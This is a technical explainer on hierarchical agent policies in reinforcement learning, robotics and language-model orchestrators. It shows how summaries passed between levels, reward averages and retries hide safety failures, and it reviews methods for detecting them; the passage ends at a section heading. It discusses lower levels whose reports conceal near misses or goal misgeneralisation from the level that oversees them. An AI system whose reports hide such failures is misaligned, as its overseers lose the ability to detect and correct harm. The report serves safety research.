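# How Hierarchical and Abstracted Agent Policies Hide Safety Failures

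## What is a hierarchical policy?

A hierarchical policy is a decision rule with levels. An upper level picks a subtask, and a lower level picks the actions that carry it out. Engineers build such policies into reinforcement-learning agents (programs that learn by trial and reward), robots, and software agents that run on large language models. The upper level has many names, including manager, planner, controller and orchestrator, but this report calls it the high level. The high level usually doesn't follow the lower level's work step by step. It assigns a subtask and later receives a short summary of the result. Not having to track every step is much of the reason for using levels, but it also means that something can go wrong at the lower level without appearing in the summary.

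### States, actions and returns

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) gives the most widely used formal account of hierarchy. It starts from ordinary reinforcement learning, where an agent acts in discrete time steps. At each step, the agent observes the state, a description of its present situation, and chooses an action. The environment then produces a new state and a reward, a number that scores what just happened. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in every state.

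Training tries to raise the return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a delay of ten steps cuts a reward of 1 to about 0.35. A state's value is the expected return from that state.

A flat policy chooses a basic action at every step. For a hypothetical hospital robot that delivers medicine, the basic actions are motor commands. The robot issues several each second, so one delivery may take thousands. In a hierarchical version, the high level chooses among three skills: "fetch" collects the medicine from the pharmacy, "cross the ward" carries it to the right bed, and "hand over" gives it to the patient or a nurse. If all goes well, the high level makes three decisions per delivery.

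### Options

Sutton and colleagues call a skill of this kind an option and define it as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩. I is the set of states in which the option may start. π is the sub-policy, the rule that picks basic actions while the option runs. β is the stopping rule, which gives for each state the probability that the option ends there. Their example is an option for opening a door. It may start wherever a door is present, its sub-policy has the agent reach for, grasp and turn the knob, and it ends when the agent recognises that the door is open.

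Sutton and colleagues' second example, a mobile robot that docks with its battery charger, shows that an option can end without succeeding, which matters for safety. The option may start when the charger is in sight. It stops when the robot has docked or has strayed out of sight of the charger. They also allow stopping rules that depend on everything since the option began, so an option can also end because it has run out of time.

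Many systems simplify the triple. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) note in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an overview of the field, that researchers often let options start in any state and often end them after a fixed number of steps. Even *Safe Option-Critic* (Jain, Khetarpal and Precup, 2018), a method for learning safer options, assumes that every option can start in any state. With these simplifications, the start set no longer restricts where an option can begin, and the stopping rule depends only on the number of steps taken.

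The usual way to run options is call-and-return. The high level picks an option that can start in the current state, and the sub-policy acts until the stopping rule ends the option. The high level picks again only after that. The agent therefore cannot change course during an option, even when new circumstances have made the option a poor choice. Klissarov and colleagues call this drawback "commitment."

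Sutton and colleagues' remedy is to let the agent interrupt an option before it finishes. At each step the agent compares the value of continuing with the current option, Q(s, o), with the value of choosing afresh, V(s), and drops the option if continuing is worth less. If the options stay fixed, the interrupting agent's expected return is at least as high as that of an agent that always waits for its options to finish. However, the agent has to evaluate its choice more often, which loses some of the benefit of using options, and if it is still learning its options, it may cut them all off after a single step. The comparison also considers only expected reward, so a robot that scrapes a bed on its way through the ward has no reason to interrupt its option unless the scrape lowers the value of continuing.

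To plan with options, the high level needs a prediction of what each one will do. Sutton and colleagues show that two quantities suffice. One is the expected reward collected along the way, discounted as above. The other combines where the option ends with how long it takes:

p(s, o, s′) = Σₖ γᵏ · Pr(o, started in s, ends in s′ after k steps)

Suppose "cross the ward" always ends at the bed, half the time after 10 steps and half the time after 20. With γ = 0.9, the sum is 0.5 × 0.349 + 0.5 × 0.122, or about 0.235. This number does not describe the route, but together with the expected reward, it is all a planner needs to know about the crossing to choose well by the standard of return.

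Planning and learning methods for single actions carry over to options on this basis. These methods treat each option as an "indivisible, opaque unit", although the definition of an option does not require this. Most of the 1999 paper is about looking inside options so that an agent can interrupt them, learn from fragments of them and improve them.

### The same structure in three places

In reinforcement learning, the high level may pick from a list of separate options, or it may set targets for one goal-conditioned sub-policy, which takes each target as an extra input and tries to reach it. *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes HIRO, a system of the second type. Every c steps, its high level sets a new goal state for the lower level, whether or not the agent has reached the previous one. A fixed formula rewards the lower level for reaching the goal. In feudal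 reinforcement learning, an older related approach, managers set subgoals for workers. Klissarov and colleagues describe these managers as operating under information hiding, meaning that they work from a simplified state that leaves out the details the workers handle.

In robotics, the high level can be a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text and produces text. Given a camera image and an instruction such as "bring bed 12 its tablets", it writes the next step in words. A second network, the action model, turns those words and the camera stream into motor commands. Systems for video games have the same layout. Klissarov and colleagues describe JARVIS-1, a Minecraft agent with a language-model planner. The planner uses a memory of plans that worked before to write short-range subgoals, checks them in a simulated run and sends them to a low-level controller. Execution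 stops when the agent reaches the goal, a step limit expires, or the environment signals an error. After an execution failure, the planner diagnoses the problem and writes a new plan, which works as long as some signal of the failure reaches the planner.

In language-model agent systems, an orchestrator is a model that splits a job into pieces and delegates them to other agents, each with its own instructions and tools. It may also load a skill, meaning stored instructions or code for a recurring task. Klissarov and colleagues say that skills in language-model agents are most often defined by plain-language descriptions. In their version of the triple for such a skill, the skill may start in any state, the model itself is the sub-policy, and the skill ends when the model stops generating text, which means the worker determines when its own work is over.

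### What passes between the levels

The interface between two levels consists of the order sent down and the report sent back. A typical call looks like this in each form.

| Form | Order going down | What ends the call | Report coming back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option | The option's name | The stopping rule | The end state, the reward collected, the number of steps |
| Goal-conditioned sub-policy | A target state | A set number of steps | The state reached, the reward collected |
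| Vision-language planner with action model | A short instruction | Success, a time limit or an error | A new camera image, perhaps a success or error signal |
| Orchestrator with agents | A written task, perhaps with files | The worker's final message | A written result |

For the hospital robot, the order for "fetch" contains the names of the medicine and the patient, and the report is "medicine on board". The order for "cross the ward" is a bed number, and the report is "arrived" or "timed out". The order for "hand over" is a patient's name, and the report is "delivered". A designer could add more to these reports, such as the route, the forces on the bumper or a video of the trip, but each addition gives the high level more to process. If a report contained everything, the high level would be left with the flat problem that the hierarchy was meant to avoid.

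### Why build agents this way

Hierarchy shortens planning, as Sutton and colleagues show in a small grid of four rooms joined by hallways. Each move goes the intended way with probability 2/3, and the goal is in a hallway. They computed the value of every cell by sweeping repeatedly over the grid. With single moves, correct values spread outward from the goal by one cell per sweep, so most cells still had a value of zero after two sweeps. With eight options that each lead to a hallway, two sweeps gave accurate values for every cell and a complete optimal policy.

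How well a hierarchy works depends on how well its skills fit the task. In the same experiment, the hallway options alone could not solve the planning task when the goal was in the middle of a room, because they lead only to hallways. Sutton and colleagues had to put the single moves back in.

Levels also help with credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier decision caused a later result. Henaff, Fujimoto and Rabbat (2025), in *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, give the example of a traveller from New York to Paris who is scored after every joint movement on how close they are to Paris. This score would favour standing in the easternmost corner of a room over taking the subway to the airport. The trip is far easier to learn as a handful of choices such as "go to the airport". Skills can also be reused, so a robot that can carry medicine across a ward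 may be able to carry blankets across it. Jain and colleagues hope that a hierarchy will be safe automatically if every part respects the safety conditions, but this holds only if the connections between the parts are safe too.

Learned hierarchies have rarely been trained at the scale behind recent progress elsewhere in machine learning. Henaff and colleagues report that researchers typically train hierarchical agents on millions of samples and flat ones on billions. One obstacle is that different copies of the agent run different sub-policies with different rewards at any given moment, which makes the computation hard to batch. Henaff and colleagues avoid this by using a single network for all levels, and their system runs about 25 times faster than earlier hierarchical methods. They trained it on the game NetHack for 20 billion frames according to the abstract, or 30 billion steps according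 to the introduction, and it clearly beat flat agents. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one game, and the experimental evidence on how learned hierarchies behave still comes largely from small agents.

Robots and language-model agents also use hierarchies, but their builders don't have to train the whole hierarchy together. They can use a pretrained model as the high level and connect it to skills that already exist. They can then adapt the model's choices by adding a few examples or execution traces to its input. Klissarov and colleagues caution that researchers do not yet understand well how robust this adaptation is or how far it generalises.

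### Distribution shift

Any trained policy may encounter situations unlike those it was trained on, which is called distribution shift. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a pretrained skill for opening doors. The agent doesn't have to learn the motor control again, but the skill may fail on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle, where a more flexible low-level policy could have succeeded. The high-level policy can select "open the door" but nothing finer, so it may have no way to trigger the jiggle.

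A hierarchy can also produce such shifts by itself, because each skill starts wherever the previous one stopped. If an engineer retrains "fetch" and the robot now carries its tray on the left, "cross the ward" begins from states it never met in training, even though nothing in the hospital has changed. Henaff and colleagues train their options on the states that the whole system produces, to avoid the hand-off errors that come from training each option separately. The high level has a similar problem while the sub-policies are still learning. The same order leads to different behaviour as they change, so experience collected earlier becomes unreliable for training. HIRO includes a correction for this.

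### Abstraction and hidden failure

An abstraction gives a single label to many different situations. "Arrived at bed 12" covers a smooth crossing, a slow one, and one in which the robot shoved a drip stand against the wall. *Defining Object Types and Options Using MDP Homomorphisms* gives conditions under which merging situations this way is exact. States with the same label must yield the same rewards under matching actions, and must lead to the same labels with the same probabilities. These conditions preserve the task as the reward defines it. If the reward doesn't depend on the drip stand, and the stand's position affects nothing else that the abstract description tracks, then merging the smooth crossing with the one that moved the stand is an exact abstraction of the delivery task.

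Options by themselves abstract only over time, because the high level still receives the full state in which the option ended. According to Sutton and colleagues, an agent that plans this way with correct models of its options is guaranteed to achieve the value it planned for. This guarantee generally does not hold for planning over merged states, even when the models are correct. Feudal managers merge states, as do planners and orchestrators that work from written summaries, so what a summary omits matters a great deal in practice.

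A failure at one level is hidden when the level above receives a report that an acceptable course of events would also have produced. In symbols, if τ is everything that happens during a call and ρ(τ) is the report on it, a failure in τ is hidden when ρ(τ) = ρ(τ′) for some acceptable τ′. This can happen only if ρ is many-to-one, meaning that different courses of events can produce the same report, which is true of every practical report.

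Whether a failure is hidden depends on what the interface reports to the high level. Suppose the robot jams in a doorway with the medicine on board until its time limit expires. If the interface reports "timed out", the failure is visible, and a high level that continues anyway makes its own error. If the interface reports only "finished", the same failure is hidden, and the high level's next order is "hand over". A failure can be hidden whatever its cause. The skill may have been incompetent in a new situation, which is a capability failure, or it may have competently pursued an unintended goal, which is goal misgeneralisation. Either can stay hidden without one level deceiving another.

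## What does the high level fail to see?

To choose between options, the high level needs a prediction for each of them, and the usual prediction is an average. The expected return of option o, started in state s, is

R(s, o) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ]

where k is the number of steps the option runs and E takes the average over every way the run could go. This average and a prediction of where the option ends are enough to plan well by the standard of return. They are not enough to plan safely, because a harmless option and a dangerous one can have the same average and the same end state.

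### Averages and rare disasters

Suppose the hospital robot has two versions of "cross the ward", both of which end at the right bed. The careful version gets a reward of −20 on every run, mostly because of the time it takes. The hasty version gets −15 in 99 runs out of 100, but in the other it knocks a patient down and gets −515. Without discounting, the hasty version's expected return is 0.99 × (−15) + 0.01 × (−515) = −20, so a planner that maximises expected return ranks the two equally.

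The high level does receive the −515 when it occurs. In the standard formalism, as *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) describes it, the agent receives the total reward for an option's duration before it makes its next decision. That total already leaves out some detail, since −20 could mean twenty steps at −1 each, or ten such steps and one collision at −10. The −515 is lost afterwards, when the learning rule includes it in a running average.

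Testing may also miss the accident. There is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that 100 test runs of the hasty version contain no accident. The measured average would then be −15, and the hasty version would look better. Much larger tests can have the same weakness. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) compares two trained policies for hedging financial risk. Their average errors were nearly indistinguishable on 100,000 ordinary simulated markets, but when the test covered only the most extreme 0.1% of market outcomes, one policy made smaller errors over much of the range.

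A planner that considers only average reward can accept a higher risk of loss, as a space-mission simulation shows. *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Abdin, 2026) trains a planner that sends a spacecraft to inspect up to four satellites per mission. The planner does not use options in the formal sense, but each of its choices starts a long operation with an uncertain result. A risky inspection fails 15% of the time and then incurs an 8-point penalty, while a success earns 2.5 points more than a safe inspection of the same satellite. On average, the risky inspection is worth more. A planner trained on the average alone earned 8.96 points per mission and ended 12.9% of its missions with a net loss. Abdin then subtracted a penalty for variance, the average squared distance from the mean, when scoring each choice.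 With the heaviest variance penalty, net losses fell to 7.5% of missions, and the average fell to 6.66 points.

Another option is to look at the bad outcomes directly. *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026) uses a form of conditional value at risk that averages the reward over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. For the worst 5% of runs, the careful crossing scores −20 and the hasty one scores −115, because one in five of those hasty runs is the accident. But calculating this measure requires an estimate of the whole spread of outcomes, and it is harder to plan with. Expected returns add up along a sequence of skills (with discounting for later ones), so a planner can evaluate a delivery from three stored numbers. Three stored tail values do not give the tail value of the whole delivery, because the worst 5% of deliveries are not necessarily those in which all three skills had outcomes in their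 own worst 5%.

### What happened on the way

Like the option models of Sutton and colleagues, newer models of skills leave out the route. The model in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), a work on verifiable robots, includes only the end state and the duration, and the one in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) includes only the end state. Klissarov and colleagues describe a similar record in skill chaining, a method that builds options backwards from a goal so that each one leads to the next. Its high level usually learns from the start state, the option, the summed reward and the end state. They count these "jumpy transitions" among the reasons the method assigns credit efficiently, so leaving out the route is useful for learning.

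The high level's record can leave out near misses that matter for safety. Suppose a hospital robot reaches bed 12 on time after passing a patient's drip line at full speed with two centimetres to spare. Nothing moved and the reward didn't change, so the record is the same as if the robot had passed with a metre to spare. An engineer would need to know about the near miss to fix the skill before it hurt anyone. A language-model worker's written result can also omit near misses.

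The high level also acts less often than the low level. In *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026), agents make decisions at fixed intervals and hold each one for τ time steps, while the physical system keeps changing at every step. If such a system checked for safety only when it made decisions, it would examine one step in twenty when τ = 20, and two robots could touch and separate between checks.

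Some damage does leave evidence in the end state. If the robot knocks over a drip stand on its way, the stand is still lying on its side when the robot arrives, and an option that returns the full state will include that fact. The high level can use it only if its own description of the state keeps that detail.

### Feudal reinforcement learning

In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993), Dayan and Hinton made withholding detail a design principle. Their agent searches a maze for a goal. They divide the maze into quarters, then divide each quarter into quarters, down to single squares, and assign a manager to each region at each level. A manager can order the level below to move north, south, east or west into a neighbouring region, or to search for the goal in the current one. Two rules govern what passes between the levels.

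Under reward hiding, a manager rewards the worker below it for reaching its assigned subgoal, even if that subgoal doesn't help with the larger task. A worker that misses its subgoal earns nothing, even if it happens to achieve what the manager ultimately wanted. Low levels can therefore become competent early in training, before the agent has found the goal. In the hospital robot, the "cross the ward" skill would earn full reward for reaching bed 12 if the manager sent it there, even if the medicine belonged at bed 21. Its high rewards would be evidence that it follows orders, but not that patients get the right medicine.

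Under information hiding, a manager needs to know the state only at the level of detail of its own choices. Workers do not know what task their manager received from above, and the manager's superior does not know which choices the manager made to satisfy an order. Dayan and Hinton make exceptions for the conditions under which an order counts as satisfied and some measure of the cost of carrying it out, both of which managers must know.

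"Feudal Reinforcement Learning" gives good reasons for not telling workers about the larger task. In a 32-by-32 maze, the feudal agent was slower than an ordinary flat learner at first, but then learned to reach the goal much faster, and it could explore efficiently after the goal was moved. The settings were tuned very little, and the paper advises care in reading the comparison. It also concedes that a worker who knew the larger task could sometimes usefully bypass its manager. However, if every worker had that knowledge, each would face a problem as large as the whole maze.

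How much danger the two rules conceal depends mostly on the cost measure. In the maze, the cost is the length of the path, which is adequate because the maze contains nothing to damage. If the hospital robot's designer copies this choice and reports cost in metres or seconds, a scrape along a bed rail adds nothing to the cost unless it slows the robot down. The feudal rules allow the designer to add contact forces to the cost, but they make the high level depend on the designer having thought to do so.

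### When one description covers safe and unsafe situations

Dayan and Hinton's more serious concern about their own design is that the agent's future can depend on details finer than the high-level state. The high-level task is then no longer Markovian, meaning the current description is not enough to predict what comes next. They warn that this can make the problem insoluble, and they suggest adding a method that detects where this happens and switches to a finer description there. Researchers call the underlying problem state aliasing, in which situations that call for different choices share one description.

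A single yes-or-no variable can determine whether a route is safe. In a simulation from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026), an agent drives through a grid town to a fixed goal. It observes its two coordinates and whether it is school time, which a fair coin flip decides at the start of each episode. During school time, pedestrians stand on the shortest route, which is otherwise clear.

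Now suppose a designer gives the high level the coordinates but drops the school-time variable. The high level could learn that the shortest route leads to a violation about half the time. This average is accurate, but it is the wrong estimate for every individual day, because the route is dangerous whenever school is on and clear whenever it is off. A hazard the agent could have observed and avoided now looks random to the high level. In the hospital, the description "at the ward door" causes the same problem if it covers both the empty ward at night and the crowded one during visiting hours.

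There is a mathematical theory of how far a designer can coarsen a description before the agent's performance suffers. The exact conditions, that merged states must agree on rewards and on where matching actions lead, are strict, so researchers also study approximate ones. One useful construction ties options to the coarse states. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) defines an option of this type as one that can start anywhere within a single coarse state and ends when the agent leaves it. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) identifies four classes of such options for which the loss has a limit:

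max over s of |V\*(s) − V(s)| ≤ ℓ

V\*(s) is the best achievable value from state s, V(s) is the value under the best policy that the coarse description and its options can express, and ℓ is the limit. Under further assumptions, the thesis extends the result to hierarchies with more than two levels.

The guarantee covers every starting state, so it is stronger than a guarantee about the average start. But V is an expected return, so the guarantee protects only what the reward measures. In the driving task, the reward does reflect safety, because the agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, and an episode ends at the first safety violation. Driving into pedestrians therefore loses the reward, so a description without the school-time variable loses value, and a small enough ℓ would rule out that description.

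The protection would disappear if episodes continued after a violation and the pedestrians did not slow the car. The shortest route would then earn the same reward every day, and merging school time with the rest would be exact, with ℓ = 0. An optimal agent under this reward would drive through pedestrians in half of its episodes. Once someone has specified the hazard, a designer can prevent this by applying the merging conditions to a separate safety cost as well as to the reward, so that two states count as equivalent only if they also match on the hazard.

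### Compensation by the high level

A competent high level can hide a weak skill by compensating for it. Suppose the hospital robot's "fetch" skill includes a grasp that fails 30% of the time, and the high level repeats the grasp after a failure, up to three tries in total. If the tries are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.3³ = 0.027. The robot therefore grasps the medicine 97.3% of the time, and an engineer who looks only at this score has little reason to inspect the gripper.

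The score also responds weakly when the skill gets worse.

| Grasp fails | Success within three tries | Failed grasps per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 99.9% | 11 |
| 30% of the time | 97.3% | 42 |
| 50% of the time | 87.5% | 88 |

From the first row to the second, the grasp becomes three times as likely to fail and the number of failed grasps almost quadruples, but the task success rate drops by only 2.6 percentage points. The success rate does not include the failed grasps, which waste a little time if the gripper only closes on air but matter a great deal if it sometimes drops a glass vial.

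It is also generous to assume that the tries are independent. If the gripper fails because 30% of the packages are too slippery for it, the second and third tries fail too, and success stays at 70%. A test on a mixture of packages might score anywhere between 70% and 97.3%, so an engineer can learn little about the skill from a good score after retries unless the log also counts the tries. The score also depends on the conditions of use, and a robot that scored 97.3% with three tries scores 70% in a pharmacy where it gets only one.

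A high-level policy can learn to compensate for a skill's defect even if nobody programmed it to retry. If a robot's "cross the ward" skill tends to clip beds on the narrow side and this lowers its reward, a high-level policy trained on top of that skill may learn to prefer the longer route. The skill still has the defect, which reappears when a cleaner blocks the longer route. Testing each skill separately would reveal the clipped beds, although such tests also have gaps.

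Feudal learning has a related filter. A manager in Dayan and Hinton's maze updates its estimates only when the lower levels have done what it ordered, so that it learns only from "the fruits of the honest labour of sub-managers". This is sensible during training, because a manager should not give up on a good order just because an untrained worker failed to carry it out. But the estimates then describe how an order turns out when the workers obey it, and don't directly measure how often the workers fail.

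### Safe Option-Critic

Safe Option-Critic, by Jain and colleagues, was an early attempt to make learned options less risky. It builds on option-critic, a method that learns the sub-policies, their stopping rules and the high level's choices together. Its measure of risk is the temporal-difference error, the gap between what the agent expected and what one more step revealed:

δ = r + γU(s′, o) − Q(s, o, a)

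Here Q(s, o, a) is the value the agent predicted for taking action a while running option o in state s. The terms r + γU(s′, o) are the reward it then received plus the discounted value of the state it reached. If outcomes are predictable, δ settles near zero. If they vary, δ stays large in one direction or the other even after long training. Jain and colleagues subtract a penalty from the usual objective, so that training maximises

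E[Q(s₀, o₀) − ψ · E[δ²]]

for the first state s₀ and first option o₀ of an episode. The average of δ tends to zero as learning converges, so the average of δ² is its variance. The weight ψ sets how much return the agent should give up for predictability.

Their clearest test adds a patch of slippery "frozen" cells to the four rooms joined by hallways. An ordinary cell gives a reward of 0 and the goal gives 50. A frozen cell gives a random reward between −15 and 15, which averages 0, so an agent that maximises expected return has no reason to avoid it. The ordinary agent used the two available hallways about equally. With ψ = 0.05, the agent preferred the route without frozen cells, and its returns varied less over 200 training trials. In a second test, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the agent learned faster and had steadier returns with a weight of 0.25.

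They also trained agents on three Atari games. These are the average scores over 100 games after training:

| Weight ψ | MsPacman | Amidar | Q*Bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 2,285 | 761 | 16,881 |
| 0.05 | 2,481 | 569 | 17,642 |
| 0.10 | 2,711 | 925 | 14,490 |
| 0.15 | 2,056 | 781 | 1,478 |
| 0.25 | 2,290 | 459 | 298 |

In each game, some weight on the surprise penalty beats no penalty, but the best weight differs between games. On Q*Bert, raising it from 0.05 to 0.15 cut the agent's score by over 90%. The gains are also modest compared with the spread in scores between individual plays of the same game, which for Q*Bert without the penalty had a standard deviation of 6,107. These scores show that penalising surprise can help an agent play, but not that it prevents harm.

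The four-rooms test is closer to a test of safety, but Jain and colleagues define an unsafe cell as one with a variable reward, and that variability is what the penalty measures. A hazard with a constant reward gives the penalty nothing to measure. If the robot scrapes the same bed rail on every crossing, the agent learns to predict the result perfectly, δ goes to zero, and so does the penalty.

Variance also treats unusually good and unusually bad results alike. The hasty crossing has a variance of 2,475 and the careful one has none, so a variance penalty correctly favours the careful one. But suppose a third crossing collects −25 in 99 runs and +475 in the last, perhaps because a nurse occasionally gives the robot an urgent extra delivery. It has the same average of −20 and the same variance of 2,475 as the hasty crossing, but nobody gets hurt. A penalty on variance alone cannot distinguish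 this crossing from the one that knocks a patient down.

Abdin's spacecraft experiments provide evidence of the same weakness. The most cautious learned planner had a variance of 20.2 and ended with a net loss of points in 7.5% of missions. Abdin also computed the plans with the highest possible average score for a given variance. The plan with a variance of 20.5 ended with a net loss in 11.6% of missions. Since loss rates can differ this much at nearly the same variance, anyone who wants fewer losses has to measure them directly.

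Safe Option-Critic has a further limit of its own, which is that its penalty applies only to the first state and option of each episode and leaves the gradient for the stopping rules unchanged. The four-rooms agent started from random cells, which probably helped, since most cells then served as a first state at some point. The penalty would do little directly to make "cross the ward" predictable for a delivery robot that always starts at its charger and begins with "fetch". Jain and colleagues suggest extending the penalty to every state and option in the episode.

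### Thresholds and separate safety estimates

In *Situational Awareness by Risk-Conscious Skills*, Mankowitz, Tamar and Mannor (2016) trained a high-level policy to maximise the probability that the total reward passes a threshold β. They tested it in simulated football, with a striker one goal down and 150 time steps left. An agent trained on expected return learned to collect small rewards for dribbling and for standing on the ball. It scored 1.7 goals per 100 episodes, compared with 74.3 for the threshold agent.

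This large improvement came from taking more risk. The goalkeeper captured the ball about 21 times per 100 episodes, compared with about 7 when the same method trained an agent to protect a lead. A threshold doesn't distinguish a narrow miss from a catastrophe. If the hospital sets β = −18, the careful crossing never passes and the hasty one passes 99% of the time, so the criterion selects the version that injures patients. With β = −30, it selects the careful one.

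Ascari and colleagues take safety out of the reward altogether. Their method learns a second number for each option, the probability that the whole run is safe:

P(safe | s, o) = E[P(safe | s₀, a₀) × P(safe | s₁, a₁) × … ]

The product includes every step until the option ends. Written rules, such as "entering a cell with a pedestrian is unsafe", supply the probability for each step, and the method learns from experience how these probabilities combine over an option. One dangerous step in the middle lowers the product even if the option ends in a good place, so the product includes information about the path that an end-state report leaves out. The high level then multiplies its preference for each option by this product and rescales the results.

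On the larger of two town maps, Ascari and colleagues compared their option-level method with two other agents that also chose among options and consistently solved the task. When the method learned its safety estimates during training, it had 87% fewer violations than an agent with no protection and 83% fewer than one that treated safety as a constraint on training. With estimates learned beforehand, it had close to zero violations. On the smaller map, where the car repeats its previous move 30% of the time whatever the agent chooses, they also compared the method with a shield that looks one step ahead. It had 75% fewer violations than that shield, or 98% fewer with estimates learned beforehand.

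These are good results under favourable conditions. The rules were correct, the sensors had no noise, the designers supplied the options, and the agent could observe whether it was school time. The method counts only whether a rule was violated, so neither the severity of a violation nor a hazard missing from the rules would affect the estimate.

Rare disasters remain difficult even for this method. Suppose knocking a patient down is the only violation, so the careful crossing is safe with probability 1 and the hasty one with probability 0.99. If the high level was equally likely to choose either, rescaling raises its chance of choosing the careful one to only 50.3%. A designer could instead forbid any option whose probability of being safe is below, say, 0.999, but the system would then need safety estimates accurate to about one run in a thousand.

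## What happens when the high level sets a subgoal that cannot be reached?

A high level that picks from a fixed list of skills can only set subgoals that somebody built a skill for. Many planners instead use a generator, a learned model that produces candidate subgoals, often as a picture or a numerical description of a future state. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2025) calls these subgoals targets and points out that planners often implicitly assume the agent can reach all of them. A generator is useful because it can produce states outside its training data, but the same ability leads it to produce impossible ones. The hospital robot's generator might produce a convincing picture of the robot halfway through a gap in the wall between the pharmacy and the ward, even though the wall has no gap.

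### How an impossible subgoal gets a high value

Whether an agent can reach a target depends on where it starts, which sub-policy it uses and how long it has. Let D be the number of steps the sub-policy takes to reach target g from state s, with D = ∞ if it never gets there. Zhao and colleagues define the target's feasibility within τ steps as

Pr(D ≤ τ) = Pr(D = 1) + Pr(D = 2) + … + Pr(D = τ)

and count the target as feasible if this probability is above zero. A bed at the far end of the ward can be feasible within 100 steps and infeasible within 10.

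The agent pursues the target until it arrives or runs out of time, so the value of choosing the target is

U(s, g) = R + γᵐ · V(sₘ), with m = min(D, τ)

Here R is the discounted reward collected on the way, sₘ is the state the robot is in when it stops, and V(sₘ) is the value of continuing from there. The planner has to estimate V(sₘ) before the robot moves. It usually uses the value of the target, which is correct if the robot gets there. Otherwise, the planner has counted the value of a state the robot won't reach.

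Suppose a delivery earns 100, nothing else earns anything, and γ = 0.9. The real route to the bed takes 20 steps, so it is worth 100 × 0.9²⁰, or about 12. The imaginary gap is five steps away, and the bed is five steps beyond it. The planner therefore values the gap at 100 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 35, and sends the robot to the wall. With a limit of 15 steps on the attempt, the robot drives for five steps, pushes against the wall for ten, and is then 25 steps from the bed by the real route. If the planner picks the real route next, the true value of its first choice was 100 × 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5. If it learned nothing from the failure, it will value the gap even more highly now that the robot is closer, and choose it again.

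In a thesis that includes this research, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao (2025) concludes that most agents "blindly trust the targets they hallucinate".

### Three kinds of target

To study the problem, Zhao and colleagues built a small grid world in which they could compute the true feasibility of every target. The agent moves one square at a time, looking for a sword and a shield, and earns its only reward by reaching a monster with both in hand. Lava squares end the episode, as does approaching the monster without both items. The agent cannot put an item down once it has picked it up, so some moves can never be undone. This gives three kinds of target:

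| Target | In the grid world | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable | A free square that the agent can walk to | A bed across the ward |
| Never reachable | An agent enclosed by lava, or a grid with no agent in it | The gap in the wall |
| Unreachable from here | An agent without a sword, once it has the sword | The pharmacy, once its door has locked behind the robot |

A subgoal that is unreachable from the agent's current state is easy to overlook because it is a real state. The agent may have been in it a minute ago, so checking whether the subgoal image looks realistic would not catch the problem.

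A target can also stand for a set of states, such as "within one square of the door". Zhao and colleagues prove that removing the unreachable states from the set doesn't change its feasibility, so the target is feasible as long as one reachable state is left. A vague subgoal can therefore pass a feasibility test because of a state that nobody had in mind.

In the grid world, about 3% of the generator's targets were never reachable and about 5% were unreachable from the agent's current state, even though Zhao and colleagues had chosen a training method that kept the second rate down. A planner can select unreachable targets more often than these rates suggest, because it searches for the highest value and impossible shortcuts tend to have high values.

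The danger grows when a plan is a chain of subgoals, because one unreachable subgoal makes the whole plan fail. LEAP, one of the planners tested, starts its search with 512 candidate chains of up to three subgoals and improves them over ten rounds. If 8% of subgoals were unreachable, independently of each other, about 22% of random three-subgoal chains would contain at least one. The search would then start with over 100 faulty candidates.

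### An evaluator that counts steps

Zhao and colleagues leave the generator alone and attach a second network, the evaluator, which estimates how long the agent will take to reach a proposed target. For each step the agent takes from s to s′, the evaluator updates its estimate by a simple rule:

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g)

The count on the right is zero if s′ satisfies the target, and infinite if the episode has ended without reaching it. The counts settle at the true number of steps if the target is reachable. If it isn't, no state has a count of zero, so each update raises the estimate.

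The evaluator learns a distribution of arrival times, because an average would not give the feasibility. It outputs a histogram with 16 bins, one for each number of steps, except that the last bin covers everything longer, including "never". Adding up the first τ bins gives the feasibility within τ steps, so the same evaluator works for planners with different time limits. However, it can't distinguish a reachable target 20 steps away from an impossible one, because both fall into the last bin. If the planner rejects a target, it can get another from the generator or explore at random.

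### Why training on reached targets is not enough

The evaluator learns from pairs of a starting state and a target, which usually come from hindsight relabelling. After an attempt, the training program replaces the original target with a state the agent reached. If the robot set out for bed 21 and ended up at bed 12, the attempt becomes a successful example of how to reach bed 12. This makes very efficient use of experience, which is a large part of why goal-conditioned sub-policies are practical to train.

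When an evaluator's training targets come only from later in the same episode, the agent reached all of them, so the data contains no unreachable targets. The evaluator can then assess the gap in the wall only by its resemblance to training images, and a picture of a robot in a gap resembles many pictures of robots in doorways. More data of the same kind doesn't fix this. Drawing targets from the whole episode, including earlier states, adds some pairs with unreachable targets, but a short episode covers little of the world.

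Zhao and colleagues add two further sources of targets. The generator supplies targets like those the planner will later have to assess, and other episodes of the same task supply states the agent has actually visited. Suppose the agent picked up the shield first in one episode and the sword first in a later one. Pairing the sword-only state with the earlier shield-only state gives the evaluator a real state that the agent cannot reach from its current one. By default, 50% of targets come from the same episode and 25% from each new source. The same-episode share stays large because nearby, reachable targets matter most, and an evaluator that wrongly rejects them leads the planner to worse choices.

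### What the evaluator changed

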